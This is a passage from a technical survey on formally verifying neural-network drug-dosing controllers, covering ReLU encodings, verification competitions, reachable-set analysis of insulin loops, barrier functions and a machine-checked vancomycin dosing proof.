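If $a=1$, the third inequality becomes $y\le z$. Together with $y\ge z$ this forces $y=z$, and $y\ge0$ then requires $z\ge0$. If $a=0$, the fourth inequality and $y\ge0$ force $y=0$, and $y\ge z$ then requires $z\le0$. In each case the other upper limit has no effect. Engineers call these big-M constraints, after the large constant, often written $M$, that switches an inequality off. Here the constants are $-l$ and $u$.

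For the second unit in the example, the two upper limits are $y\le x-a$ and $y\le2a$. When $a=0$, the dose is $x$, which is at most 1. When $a=1$, the dose is 1, so the solver returns a dose range of 0 to 1.

If $a$ may also take fractional values, the two upper limits meet at $a=x/3$, which gives $y\le\tfrac23x$, the top edge of the triangle. Solvers start with this easier problem to get a bound, and then try 0 and 1 for the variables that came out fractional.

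The encoding is exact only if $l$ and $u$ are true bounds on the unit's input. Suppose the input can fall to −3 but the encoding uses $l=-1$. With $a=0$ the third inequality becomes $0\le-3+1$, which is false, and $a=1$ also violates the constraints, so the solver excludes that input without warning. The inequalities that Kushner, Bortz and colleagues printed in 2018 for the pump limit have this fault.

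The triangle method can be looser than it was in this example. The controller $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ gives nothing until the request passes one unit, then rises to the same cap. Its true range is also 0 to 1, but now the inputs to both ReLUs can change sign, and the method draws a separate triangle for each.

| Method | Capped dose | Capped dose with a one-unit threshold | Main cost |
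|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −2 to 3 | −1 to 2 | two runs of the network |
| Zonotope | 0 to 1.67 | −0.67 to 1.67 | one more error term for each unit that can change sign |
| Triangle, or a single line with the best slope | 0 to 1 | −0.33 to 1.33 | a linear program, or repeated backward passes |
| Star sets with splitting | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | up to twice the work for each unit that can change sign |
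| Binary variables | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | up to twice the work for each unit that can change sign |

*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives an encoding of a single unit that stays as tight as possible when the variable $a$ takes fractional values. The encoding uses each of the unit's inputs separately, while the triangle relaxation uses only their weighted sum $z$. The number of inequalities grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

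Everett notes that exact analysis of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The imitation network that Castillo and colleagues built for the University of Virginia's insulin controller has 384 ReLU units, which in principle allow $2^{384}$, or about $10^{115}$, combinations of on and off.

Solvers rarely come near such numbers, because many units never change sign over the inputs in question and so need no binary variable. Tjeng and colleagues verified image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLU units this way. On a smaller classifier of handwritten digits, they checked whether small changes to the pixels could change the answer. Once the solver had bounds on every unit, computed only for images close to the original, it took an average of 0.08 seconds and about two branches per image. When they computed the bounds for all possible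 images instead, the averages rose to 56 seconds and about 650 branches. A dosing specification resembles this harder case because it has to cover glucose from perhaps 40 to 400 mg/dL rather than a narrow band around one reading, but dosing networks are usually far smaller than image classifiers.

### What current tools can check

Developers compare their verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN came first among 13 tools. It also won the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Vibecheck, which combines linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets and binary variables, came second in 2026. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding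 assistant. PyRAT, which relies on zonotopes, came third.

The better tools combine methods. NNV, a star-set tool that came fifth, first runs simulations to look for a violation, then tries a loose over-approximation, then a tighter one, and attempts exact analysis only if these fail and time remains.

None of the 30 sets of test problems comes from drug dosing or ventilation. The closest are small controllers for aircraft and drones. The set that uses Transformers allows only tiny changes to the input, and its networks have only two or three layers. According to the organisers' report, these networks are deliberately shallow and narrow because Transformers are hard to verify. Results on this set provide little evidence about whether these tools could check the Transformer in Zhang and colleagues' insulin controller.

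The specification format also changed in 2026. It can now express properties that involve the same network more than once, such as "a larger input never gives a smaller output", and the competition added a set of such problems for an aircraft collision-avoidance network. Six years earlier, a study of glucose predictors had checked a property of this kind by building the second copy of the network by hand.

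### A forecast that rises with insulin

*Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics* (Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton, 2020) examines networks that predict glucose for a model predictive controller but do not choose doses themselves. It checks whether, with everything else equal, more insulin never raises the predicted glucose. A controller whose predictor breaks this rule could respond to low glucose by giving more insulin.

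Each network receives seven CGM readings and seven insulin amounts, covering the past 30 minutes at five-minute intervals, and forecasts glucose 60 minutes ahead. The training data came from the observation period of a clinical trial, with an average of about 38 days of records per person. The study gives the number of people as 24 in one sentence and 29 in the next. It compares three designs:

- M1 has two layers of eight ReLU units, with every input connected to every unit in the first layer.
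- M2 splits the first layer, so that some units receive only glucose readings and others only insulin amounts. The design imitates physiological models, which work out the active insulin first.
- M3 has the same split, plus constraints on the weights that force the forecast to fall or stay level as insulin rises.

The three networks had almost the same root-mean-square error on records held back from training, at 46, 47 and 46 mg/dL. The share of forecasts within 20% of the true value was 63%, 62% and 61%. Predicting that glucose will stay where it is gave an error of 56 mg/dL, with 58% of forecasts within 20%. A developer who looked only at these figures would have no strong reason to prefer any of the three networks.

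To test the property, Kushner and colleagues placed two identical copies of a network side by side. Both copies receive the same inputs, except that one insulin amount is larger in the second copy by $\varepsilon$, which can be anything from 0 to 0.1 units. The combined network outputs the difference

$$z=F(\dots,\,I_j+\varepsilon,\,\dots)-F(\dots,\,I_j,\,\dots),$$

where $F$ is the predictor and $I_j$ is the insulin amount under test. A solver then finds the largest possible $z$, using binary variables for the ReLU units. If the largest value is zero, extra insulin at that position never raises the forecast.

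The two copies have to be in one problem for the same reason that intervals failed on the capped dose. A tool that bounded the two forecasts separately and subtracted the bounds would compare a forecast from one glucose history with a forecast from another, and even a perfect predictor would seem to break the rule.

The specification also needs a set of inputs. Glucose ranged from 40 to 400 mg/dL and could change by at most 25 between readings. The insulin amount under test ranged from 0 to 5 units. The other six amounts stayed between 0 and 0.1, since two large doses within half an hour are unusual, so the property remains unchecked for a person who takes two large doses close together. Testing small increases is enough, because a larger increase is a chain of small ones.

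M1 and M2 both failed. In M2, extra insulin given 15 minutes earlier could raise the forecast by as much as 250 mg/dL per unit. The solver also returned inputs that break the rule. In one, glucose goes from 176 to 151, back to 176, and then falls steadily to 77, while the pump delivers almost nothing. Increasing one dose from 0.09 to 0.2 units raises M2's forecast from 287 to 313. Kushner and colleagues acknowledge that such a glucose pattern is rare in real patients.

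They therefore repeated the analysis with the seven glucose readings taken from each of 10,800 histories in the trial records, still letting the solver vary the insulin. The worst violations were almost as large as before. In one of these histories, the readings are 81, 79, 77, 76, 75, 72 and finally 43 mg/dL, which is dangerously low. With 0.21 units of insulin 15 minutes before the last reading, M2 forecasts 181 mg/dL an hour later, and with 0.31 units it forecasts 208 mg/dL.

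The first analysis did not cover this history because glucose falls by 29 mg/dL between the last two readings, and the limit was 25. Kushner and colleagues chose that limit as the fastest change clinicians consider reasonable, and a trial participant's sensor exceeded it. The drop may be a sensor fault, but controllers also receive faulty readings.

### Why the networks learned it

The study attributes the result to how people take insulin. Most of the pump's delivery is a slow background flow, and 98% of the insulin amounts in the data are below 0.1 units. Larger single doses, called boluses, usually come just before a meal, which raises glucose before the insulin can lower it. The network's inputs include boluses but not meals, because meal records are unreliable. In its training data, glucose often rises after a large dose, and a network trained only to reduce forecast error will use that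 pattern.

The violations varied with glucose level in a way that fits this explanation. When Kushner and colleagues restricted glucose to between 180 and 300 mg/dL, the violations were much smaller. People with high glucose often take a correction bolus without eating, and their glucose then falls, so the data in that range reflect the true effect of insulin. The violations were larger between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and between 40 and 70 mg/dL, where extra insulin is most dangerous and only 6% of the readings lie. Raising the largest permitted bolus from 5 to 10 units made no difference, because the worst cases involve small doses.

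The study didn't test this explanation directly. It had removed training examples with a recorded meal between the inputs and the forecast time, so if meals cause the pattern, they must be meals that nobody recorded or that people ate during the 30 minutes of inputs. Training a network only on data from fasting hours would help settle this.

Other learned models have this problem too. *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that bases its forecasts on how similar the current case is to past ones. It warns that such a model can fit the data and still break the rules that insulin lowers glucose and carbohydrate raises it. It therefore builds those rules into the model.

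### Building the rule into the weights

M3 does the same for a network. Every weight from an insulin input to the first layer must be zero or negative, and every later weight on the path to the output must be zero or positive. When an insulin input rises, the sums entering the first-layer units can then only fall or stay the same. A ReLU's output never rises when its input falls, so the units' outputs can't rise, and the later weights ensure that the forecast can't rise either. The first-layer weights on glucose readings can have either sign, which is why M3 needs the split first layer. Whenever a training update gives a constrained weight the wrong sign, the procedure sets that weight to zero.

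This argument is a proof that needs no search and covers all inputs, including those outside the range the solver searched. Kushner and colleagues also ran the solver on M3 and found no violation. They conclude that such guarantees over a large range of inputs are hard to get unless the network's structure and weights enforce them. Their evidence is three small networks from one data set. Enforcing the guarantees this way reduced accuracy only slightly, at least on average.

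A model can pass the test and still forecast badly, because the test compares two forecasts with each other and not with the patient's actual glucose. A predictor that always outputs 150 mg/dL would pass, since extra insulin never raises its forecast. M3's forecasts also respond less to insulin than those of M1 and M2. If they respond less than a real patient does, an MPC controller that relies on M3 could give too much insulin, because it would underestimate the effect of each dose. For the history that ends at 43 mg/dL, M2's forecast of 181 is alarming even without the extra 0.1 units of insulin, because it suggests that a person with dangerously low glucose will soon be slightly high.

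A real check on insulin's effect would need a second bound, the minimum fall in the forecast for each extra unit. The two-copy construction can test this too, by finding the largest $z$ at a fixed $\varepsilon$ and checking that it is below some negative number. That number is hard to choose because sensitivity to insulin differs between people and over the day.

All these results concern one network at one instant. The study of M1, M2 and M3 involves no optimiser, pump or patient, so M3's proof does not establish that anyone's glucose stays above 70. A bound on a controller's output is limited in the same way. The capped network from the start of this section never gives more than one unit at a reading, but with a reading every five minutes it could deliver 12 units in an hour, before the first dose had reached its peak effect. Whether it would do so depends on how glucose responds and what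 the network receives next. Bounding its behaviour over time means passing each step's range of outputs through the patient model and back into the network, and Everett points out that any looseness in the bounds then compounds from step to step.

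## Following the whole loop through time with reachable sets

To verify a closed loop, a tool has to bound the network's command and the patient's response in turn, reading after reading. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, describe the cycle that most methods share. For a drug pump, one round looks like this:

1. Start from the set of states the patient may be in at this reading, and widen it by the largest sensor error. This gives every reading the controller might receive.
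2. Bound the network's output over those readings, then apply whatever surrounds the network, such as the pump's maximum rate. This gives every command the pump might receive.
3. Solve the patient's equations for all these states and commands, over the whole time until the next reading. The pump holds its rate during that time.
4. Use the set of states at the end of that time to start the next round.

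Together, the sets from step 3 form a tube that contains every trajectory the model allows. If the tube never touches the unsafe set, for example glucose below 70 mg/dL, the loop is safe up to the horizon. If the two overlap, the result is inconclusive because the tube is an over-approximation. The usual response is to split the starting set and check each piece, or to look for a simulated run that violates the specification.

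The tube has to cover the minutes between readings as well as the readings, since a drug concentration can peak between two of them. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, criticise an earlier analysis of an aircraft collision-avoidance controller as not fully sound because it computed the reachable states only at separate instants. Their own model also accounts for the controller's computing time, so the command computed from one reading takes effect only at the next. The model covers controllers that choose from a fixed list of commands, so it would suit a network that picks one of a few preset pump rates.

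### How the error grows

Even with exact bounds on the network, the tube can widen until it is useless. Let $c$ be a drug concentration in mg/L. Suppose that half of the drug is gone by the next reading and that the pump adds half of its command $u$:

$$c_{\text{next}}=0.5c+0.5u,\qquad u=\mathrm{ReLU}(30-2c).$$

The network gives less drug when the concentration is higher. If $c$ starts between 8 and 12, then $30-2c$ is positive, so the ReLU has no effect and $c_{\text{next}}=0.5c+15-c=15-0.5c$. The true range is therefore 9 to 11 at the next reading and 9.5 to 10.5 at the one after. Its width goes from 4 to 2 to 1, and the concentration settles at 10.

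Suppose a verifier bounds the command first and then discards the link between each command and the concentration that produced it. Its bounds on the command, 6 and 14, are exact. The lowest possible next concentration then appears to be $0.5\times8+0.5\times6=7$, and the highest $0.5\times12+0.5\times14=13$. But at a concentration of 8 the network outputs a command of 14, never 6. Such impossible pairings make the range 6 wide, and another round makes it 9 wide.

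| Reading | True range | State and command treated as independent | Link kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 to 12 | 8 to 12 | 8 to 12 |
| 1 | 9 to 11 | 7 to 13 | 9 to 11 |
| 2 | 9.5 to 10.5 | 5.5 to 14.5 | 9.5 to 10.5 |
| 3 | 9.75 to 10.25 | 3.25 to 16.75 | 9.75 to 10.25 |

If 15 mg/L were the toxic limit, the proof would fail at the third reading, although the concentration never exceeds 12. A better network verifier wouldn't help, since the bounds on the command were already exact. Splitting the starting range into four equal pieces reduces the width at the first reading from 6 to 3, but the ranges still grow from there unless the verifier keeps splitting them.

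Keeping the link removes the problem. Write the starting concentration as $c=10+2e$, where $e$ can be any number from −1 to 1. The command is then $30-2(10+2e)=10-4e$, and

$$c_{\text{next}}=0.5(10+2e)+0.5(10-4e)=10-e.$$

Both terms contain the same $e$, so part of it cancels. One more round gives $10+0.5e$. These expressions give the exact ranges in the table without any cutting.

A zonotope still keeps the link between state and command when the ReLU can switch off, but with a small error. Suppose $c$ starts between 8 and 16. The command is zero when $c$ is above 15, and the true range at the next reading is 7.5 to 11. The zonotope represents the command as $u=0.875(30-2c)+r$, where $r$ lies between 0 and 1.75. Substituting this into the patient's equation gives a range of 7.125 to 11, whereas treating state and command as independent gives 4 to 15.

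Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, make the same argument against methods that apply both extreme commands at every state. They bound the command above and below by straight-line functions of the measurement, and put those functions into the equation for the next state. When they also split the starting set into smaller pieces, their bounds were five times less conservative than those of the best earlier method and took 1/150 of the computing time. Their method also allows a bounded sensor error at every step.

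### Taylor models and what they leave over

The equations that model patients are often nonlinear, and linear approximations of them are inaccurate over a wide range. A Taylor model uses a polynomial instead. It is a pair $(p, I)$ of a polynomial and an interval, and it encloses a function $f$ if $f(x)$ lies in $p(x)+I$ for every $x$ in a stated range.

Take a drug that the body clears at 10% an hour, so that $c(t)=c_0e^{-0.1t}$. If $c_0$ is between 8 and 12, then during the first hour

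$$c(t)\in c_0\,(1-0.1t+0.005t^2)+[-0.002,\,0].$$

The polynomial still contains $c_0$, so at the next reading the verifier can substitute the whole formula into its bounds on the network, and terms can cancel as $e$ did above. The interval, or remainder, is no longer expressed in terms of the starting state. It grows with every round, and when a proof fails, it is usually because the remainder has become too large.

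Wang and colleagues' tool, POLAR-Express, computes a Taylor model for each layer of the network in turn. For a ReLU that can switch, it constructs a polynomial above the function and finds the largest gap between them, which is always at the bend. It then lowers the polynomial by half the gap and adds half the gap to the remainder on each side. For inputs from −2 to 14, as in the example above, the largest gap is 1.75 with a straight line and 1.53 with a quadratic.

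Approximating a single unit more closely doesn't always give a narrower remainder after the approximation is combined with the previous layer. In one example with a smooth (sigmoid) unit, Wang and colleagues compared two cubic approximations, and the one with the smaller error had a remainder almost twice as wide after this step. POLAR-Express therefore tries two kinds of polynomial and chooses between them after the combination.

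Remainders also grow when a calculation rotates them and encloses the result in an upright box. If a square reaching from −1 to 1 on both axes is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it reaches from −1.41 to 1.41. Rotating that box by another 45 degrees requires a box from −2 to 2, even though the two rotations together would put the original square exactly back on itself. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. POLAR-Express avoids much of it by storing the original box with the product of the matrices and computing an enclosing box only at the end. The extra work grows with the square of the number of layers. The networks in its tests had two or three hidden layers, while the insulin network that Castillo and colleagues built has 24.

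Zonotopes do the same using only linear terms. Multiplying a zonotope by a matrix gives another zonotope with no error, so they take little computation, but they need more correction where the patient's equations curve. Polynomial zonotopes add products of the error terms to follow the curve. Wang and colleagues distinguish tools that bound only the shape of each reachable set from tools that approximate the function taking each starting state to its later state. The second kind can track dependencies across many readings, but its polynomials take more computation.

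### A night of insulin on the Dalla Man model

The 2017 multi-basal insulin study by Chen and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to a conventional controller, with no neural network. They used Flow\*, which computes tubes from Taylor models. They replaced the meal equations with a fitted curve, which left ten variables.

As sensed glucose rises, the controller steps up through its five pump rates at 80, 120, 180 and 300 mg/dL. As glucose falls, it steps back down at thresholds 5 mg/dL lower, so that a reading near a threshold doesn't make the pump flip back and forth. At each reading, Flow\* widens the range of possible glucose values by 10 mg/dL on each side for sensor noise and checks which rates the controller could choose. If it could choose several, Flow\* splits the tube and follows one piece for each rate.

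Over 144 readings, the pieces could multiply beyond any computer's capacity, so Chen and colleagues merge pieces from the same moment into one box. A box keeps no links between variables, so every merge loses some of the accuracy of the Taylor models. The tool used cubic polynomials and time steps of at most 0.2 minutes, so the 12 hours required at least 3,600 steps. A run took 223 to 316 seconds.

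The first set of pump rates, whose tube passed 300 mg/dL, was 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4. The second set, which met the first two requirements, was 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.2 and 1.5. Chen and colleagues left open the problem of finding five rates that also meet the third.

A neural controller would make one part of this calculation harder. The pump rate is constant within each piece of the tube, so the verifier does not have to track how the rate varies with glucose. A network's command can change with every mg/dL of glucose, and the verifier would have to carry that relation through the ten patient variables at each reading.

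### Tools for loops with a neural network

Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six alternatives on a common set of control problems. Two of the larger problems show how the tools differ. One is a car following another car, which has six variables and a network with three hidden layers of 20 units. The other is a drone with 12 variables and a network with three layers of 64 units.

| Tool | How it represents sets | Car following | Drone |
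|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR-Express | Taylor models throughout | proved in 2.8 s | proved in 529 s |
| Verisig 2.0 | Taylor models, smooth units only | proved in 1,980 s | failed during the first step, after 17,940 s |
| CORA | polynomial zonotopes | proved in 3.7 s | computed sets that missed simulated runs |
| NNV | star sets | undecided after 40 s | failed after one step |

The POLAR-Express developers ran these tests and chose the settings for the other tools, so another team might have got better results from NNV or Verisig. NNV has also become faster since then, by up to ten times on one benchmark, according to the *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024).

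CORA's failure on the drone is more worrying than a slow computation. A reachable set must contain every simulated trajectory, and CORA's did not, so a "safe" verdict based on it would have proved nothing. Wang and colleagues noticed the error because they had plotted simulations on top of the sets.

The lesson of the drug example also held for another of the alternatives, which combined $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN with Flow\* by passing only the range of commands from the first to the second. It proved none of the properties in the test. On a problem with two variables and a network with two layers of 20 units, it was still undecided after 230 seconds, while POLAR-Express took less than one second.

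Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report the newest competition results in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax ran on the same hardware. POLAR-Express, Verisig and NNV did not take part. The 12 benchmarks cover vehicles, aircraft, a spacecraft, a robot and mechanical balancing problems, but nothing from medicine. Their networks have at most five hidden layers and about a thousand units.

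CORA verified a drone model with 12 state variables across 50 controller decisions in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach extends $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN and, unlike the 2023 combination, preserves how the controller's command depends on the state when it passes bounds to Flow\*. It verified the same drone in 3,466 seconds, after splitting the starting set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only for a starting range 100 times narrower.

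The competition also showed that the timing of the loop matters. Three tools proved that a network brings a pendulum into its target range if the network holds each command until the next reading. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network acts continuously, and under that assumption the same network fails. An insulin pump holds its rate between readings, so a proof that assumed continuous action would not apply to it.

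### Why drug dosing strains these tools

Patients respond slowly, so small errors can accumulate over many rounds. In the drug example, half of any error in $c$ disappeared by the next reading, so a small error repeated every round would never build up to more than twice its size. In the Bergman model, with its typical parameters and no extra insulin, only about 13% of a glucose deviation fades in five minutes, so a repeated error can build up to nearly eight times its size.

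Delay makes this worse. Suppose each command in the drug example reaches the patient one reading late, and the pump had been running at 10 before the start. The true width then goes from 4 to 2, 3, 3.5, 1.25 and 4.1. The controller no longer settles the patient, so even the exact sets stop shrinking. Treating state and command as independent gives a width of 8.1 at the fifth step, instead of 4.1. A well-designed insulin controller allows for its delay by acting more gently, but gentle control also shrinks errors slowly.

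Glucose readings taken every five minutes add up to 288 a day. The longest run in the 2026 competition, a cart balancing a pole, has about 500 decisions in ten seconds. Most tools failed on it, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high frequency of decisions is why. CORA succeeded after shrinking the starting range to 40% of its size in each dimension. A proof for a dosing device can't shrink its starting range so freely, because people put the device on with glucose anywhere from 70 to 180 or beyond, and with different amounts of insulin still active.

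A network that reads seven glucose values and seven insulin amounts, like the predictors that Kushner and colleagues tested in 2020, needs most of those values as extra state variables. With the Dalla Man model, the total is about two dozen. A full cubic polynomial has 286 terms in ten variables and 2,925 in 24. The stored past values are easy to handle because they only move along one place at each reading, and Everett and colleagues analysed a system with 270 variables using a method built mainly for linear systems. The analysis becomes difficult when many past values are combined with nonlinear patient equations. Uncertain patient parameters and unannounced meals add further variables.

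The competition covers feed-forward networks whose output is the command. The Virginia imitation network has that form, and its 384 units are within the range of sizes tested, but its 24 layers are not. For the recurrent network of Chen, Paoletti and colleagues, the tool would have to track the network's internal memory as part of the state. If a network only forecasts glucose and an optimiser picks the dose, as in Zhang and colleagues' controller, the tool would have to bound the optimiser's output at every reading.

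### Training a network so that the proof succeeds

A developer who can still change the network can train it to be easy to verify. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, do this by including the verifier in training. They start with a network already trained by safe reinforcement learning to earn reward with few safety violations. They then use $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN to bound the set of states the system can reach after one step, then two, and so on. If the bounded set overlaps the unsafe region, they add a penalty that grows with the overlap. Training can reduce this penalty like any other error because the bounds depend smoothly enough on the network's weights.

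Improving a later step can make an earlier one worse. To prevent this, the procedure stores the starting regions that came close to the unsafe set at each step and keeps training on them. It also divides a long horizon into segments and starts each one from a box enclosing the reachable states at the end of the previous segment. The boxes discard the dependencies between variables, but they keep the memory needed for training manageable, and training favours networks for which the boxes stay small. If the procedure still cannot verify some starting states, it trains an extra controller for them, and the device picks the controller that matches the starting state.

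On five driving and drone problems, these controllers were provably safe for between 15 and 80 steps from every starting state. The best of five conventional methods for safe reinforcement learning managed between 4 and 14. The largest gain, from 8 steps to 80 in lane following, is partly due to requiring safety from every starting state. One conventional controller there was already provably safe for all 80 steps from 99.8% of the starting region, but for only 7 steps once the remaining 0.2% was included. On the drone problems, these controllers also did better when measured by the share of the starting region that was provably safe for the full horizon, which was zero for most of the conventional controllers.

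In lane following, the average reward fell to 214, compared with 320 to 383 for the conventional controllers, while on the other problems it was about the same. With a similar loss, an insulin controller could give too little insulin and let glucose run high. Wu and colleagues also represent the physical system by a ReLU network. If a patient were represented this way, the proof would not cover the difference between the network and the physiological equations, much as the proof in the 2017 study did not cover the fitted meal curve.

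The 2026 competition includes a direct test of the idea. A simulated robot has to steer around an obstacle to a goal, using one of two networks of the same size. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the other with weight updates based on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard network and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach took 135 and 22 seconds, and JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained network. With an hour of computing, a developer using CORA could verify several networks like the first or more than a thousand like the second. This difference matters when each patient group or software update needs a new proof.

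Even so, these proofs cover only a limited time. At one decision every five minutes, 80 steps would cover 6 hours and 40 minutes, which is less than a night's sleep. Wu and colleagues name this limit as the key weakness of their approach compared with proofs that cover unlimited time. Their controllers stayed safe for 500 steps in simulations from ten million sampled starting states, but safety beyond the verified steps has only been tested, not proved.

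## Proofs of safe dosing with no time limit

Wu and colleagues could guarantee at most 80 decisions because every further decision needed another round of bounding. Another kind of proof has no time limit because it uses an invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves once it is inside. If the set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the system stays safe for as long as it runs.

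In the previous section's drug example, the range from 8 to 12 mg/L is an invariant. If the concentration is in that range at one reading, it is between 9 and 11 mg/L at the next. Since 9 to 11 lies inside 8 to 12, the same calculation applies at every later reading. Between readings the concentration moves steadily from one value to the other, so it stays in the range then too. This one calculation therefore covers treatment of any length.

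A tool that computes reachable sets could prove the same thing whenever one of its sets fitted inside an earlier one, but loose bounds usually prevent this. The looser calculation for the same drug turned the range 8 to 12 into 7 to 13, which doesn't fit inside the original range.

### Barrier functions

A safe set is not always an invariant. In the Bergman model, a patient at 70 mg/dL with too much insulin already at work falls below 70 whatever the controller does. A proof for insulin therefore needs a smaller set that also limits the insulin in the body.

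Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the standard test for an invariant to work by Nagumo in the 1940s. The test uses a function $h$ that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Under a mild condition on $h$, the system can't leave the set if $h$ is not decreasing at any point on the edge. Engineers call such an $h$ a barrier function. The test involves only rates of change, so it doesn't require solving the equations or following a trajectory.

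Take a drug that flows into a vein at a rate $u$, in a patient whose body clears 10% of it an hour and whose volume is 50 litres, with a limit of 20 mg/L:

$$\dot c=-0.1\,c+\frac{u}{50},\qquad h=20-c.$$

At the limit of 20 mg/L, $\dot h=2-u/50$, which is not negative as long as $u$ is at most 100 mg per hour. The drug then enters no faster than the body removes it.

This test restricts the controller only at the edge of the set. Ames and colleagues use a condition that applies throughout the set, $\dot h\ge-\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha$ is any increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. With $\alpha(h)=0.5h$, the infusion rate must satisfy $u\le500-20c$. This rule allows 260 mg per hour at 12 mg/L and 100 mg per hour at 20 mg/L. If a modelling error has let the concentration reach 22 mg/L, the rule allows only 60 mg per hour, and the concentration then falls by 1 mg/L per hour. Because the rule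 is linear in $u$, software can find the smallest change that makes a network's proposed rate satisfy it.

Singh and colleagues use a similar argument for their insulin controller. Their invariant has three bands, for glucose, remote insulin action and plasma insulin, and all three values must start inside their bands. The bands narrow over time towards fixed widths. Faster narrowing is harder for the controller to achieve, so the narrowing rate appears in the theorem's conditions. The proof supposes that plasma insulin reaches the edge of its band at some first moment, then derives a contradiction from the direction in which insulin would have to be moving. It treats the other two bands in turn.

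These conditions assume the controller can react continuously. That is a fair approximation for a pump that adjusts every few minutes, but not for a large dose every 12 hours. After such a dose, the concentration may rise for hours with no chance of correction, so the proof has to account for the whole rise when the controller chooses the dose.

### Vancomycert

Sirman and colleagues prove safe dosing with no time limit for their neural vancomycin controller. The network takes in drug concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLU units, and outputs the dose to give every 12 hours. They trained it on a simulation of 50 patients over 24 days, in which a rule-based controller chose the doses. With one record per patient every 12 hours, the simulation produced about 2,400 examples for a network with about 9,000 weights.

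Their theorem covers any starting concentration up to a limit $C_{\text{safe}}$, any number of doses, and any fixed interval between doses that is at least as long as a dose takes to reach its peak. It guarantees that the total concentration from these doses never exceeds $C_{\text{safe}}$. The network has to meet one condition: the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose must stay within the limit. In the one-compartment model, with absorption rate $k_a$, elimination rate $k_e$ and volume $V_d$, the condition on a dose $D$ is

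$$c+\frac{D\,k_a}{V_d(k_a-k_e)}\left(e^{-k_et^*}-e^{-k_at^*}\right)\le C_{\text{safe}},\qquad t^*=\frac{\ln(k_a/k_e)}{k_a-k_e}.$$

An induction over the doses extends this to unlimited time. Suppose the concentration has stayed within the limit up to a given dose. Every earlier dose has passed its peak, so the drug already in the blood can only decline from its current concentration $c$. The new dose adds at most its own peak. The condition keeps the sum of $c$ and that peak within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies.

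### The largest dose the condition allows

Take an absorption rate of 1.0 per hour, an elimination rate of 0.1 per hour, a volume of 50 litres, a limit of 20 mg/L and a current level of 12 mg/L. These constants are illustrative. The new dose peaks after $\ln(10)/0.9$, or 2.56 hours. At the peak, absorption and elimination balance, which simplifies the long expression above to

$$C_{\text{peak}}=\frac{D}{V_d}\,e^{-k_et^*}=\frac{D}{50}\times0.774.$$

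Each milligram therefore adds at most 0.0155 mg/L. The patient's concentration is 8 mg/L below the limit, so the largest permitted dose is $8/0.0155$, or about 517 mg.

The true peak after that dose is only about 17.7 mg/L, because the original 12 mg/L declines while the new dose is being absorbed. The condition leaves out that decline, and an exact calculation that included it would allow about 670 mg. Twelve hours after a 517 mg dose, the level is about 7.1 mg/L and the condition allows up to 835 mg.

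The interval requirement is essential. A patient with no drug in the blood may receive up to 1,292 mg. One minute later, almost none of that dose has reached the blood, so a controller that checked again would approve the same dose, and the two doses together would raise the blood concentration to a peak of nearly 40 mg/L.

In the model used by Sirman and colleagues, the sum of the individual dose curves gives the total concentration exactly, because elimination is proportional to concentration and each curve already includes its share of the elimination. They describe the sum as an over-approximation, reasoning that the body eliminates more drug when the total concentration is higher. This mistake does not invalidate the proof, but the only safety margin comes from ignoring the decline of drug left from earlier doses.

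### Three programs, one proof

For fixed patient constants, the condition is linear in the concentration and the dose. With the constants above, it is $c+0.0155\,D\le20$. Marabou, a solver for ReLU networks, can check such an inequality by searching the stated input ranges for a counterexample. It cannot handle the exponentials or the unlimited number of doses, so Sirman and colleagues handle those in Rocq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a human-written proof. The developer writes the condition once in Vehicle, a specification language, which translates it into queries for Marabou and a statement that the Rocq proof can use.

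Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, describe the general scheme. If $\psi$ is the condition on the network and $\Phi$ is the safety of the whole system, the proof has two parts:

$$\psi(\mathcal N)\quad\text{and}\quad\forall f.\ \psi(f)\Rightarrow\Phi(f).$$

The solver proves the first part for one network $\mathcal N$, while the proof assistant proves the second for every dosing function $f$, so a retrained network needs only a new solver run. Rocq accepts Marabou's answer without checking it, so the result also depends on the tool chain being correct.

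Their paper includes the same vancomycin case, with a network of the same size. The main difference is that Daggitt and colleagues used the safety condition itself in training, to show that a network can satisfy it, whereas Sirman and colleagues describe ordinary training on the simulated doses. Marabou then verified the network. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long. It needed a new lemma about the slope of the larger of two functions, because the formula for total concentration replaces negative values with zero. The lemma is now part of a public Rocq library.

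They also prove a simpler result in four proof assistants, that a car stays on the road in a shifting crosswind. The car proof allows an error of up to 0.25 units in each position reading, while the dosing proof assumes that each concentration reading is exact.

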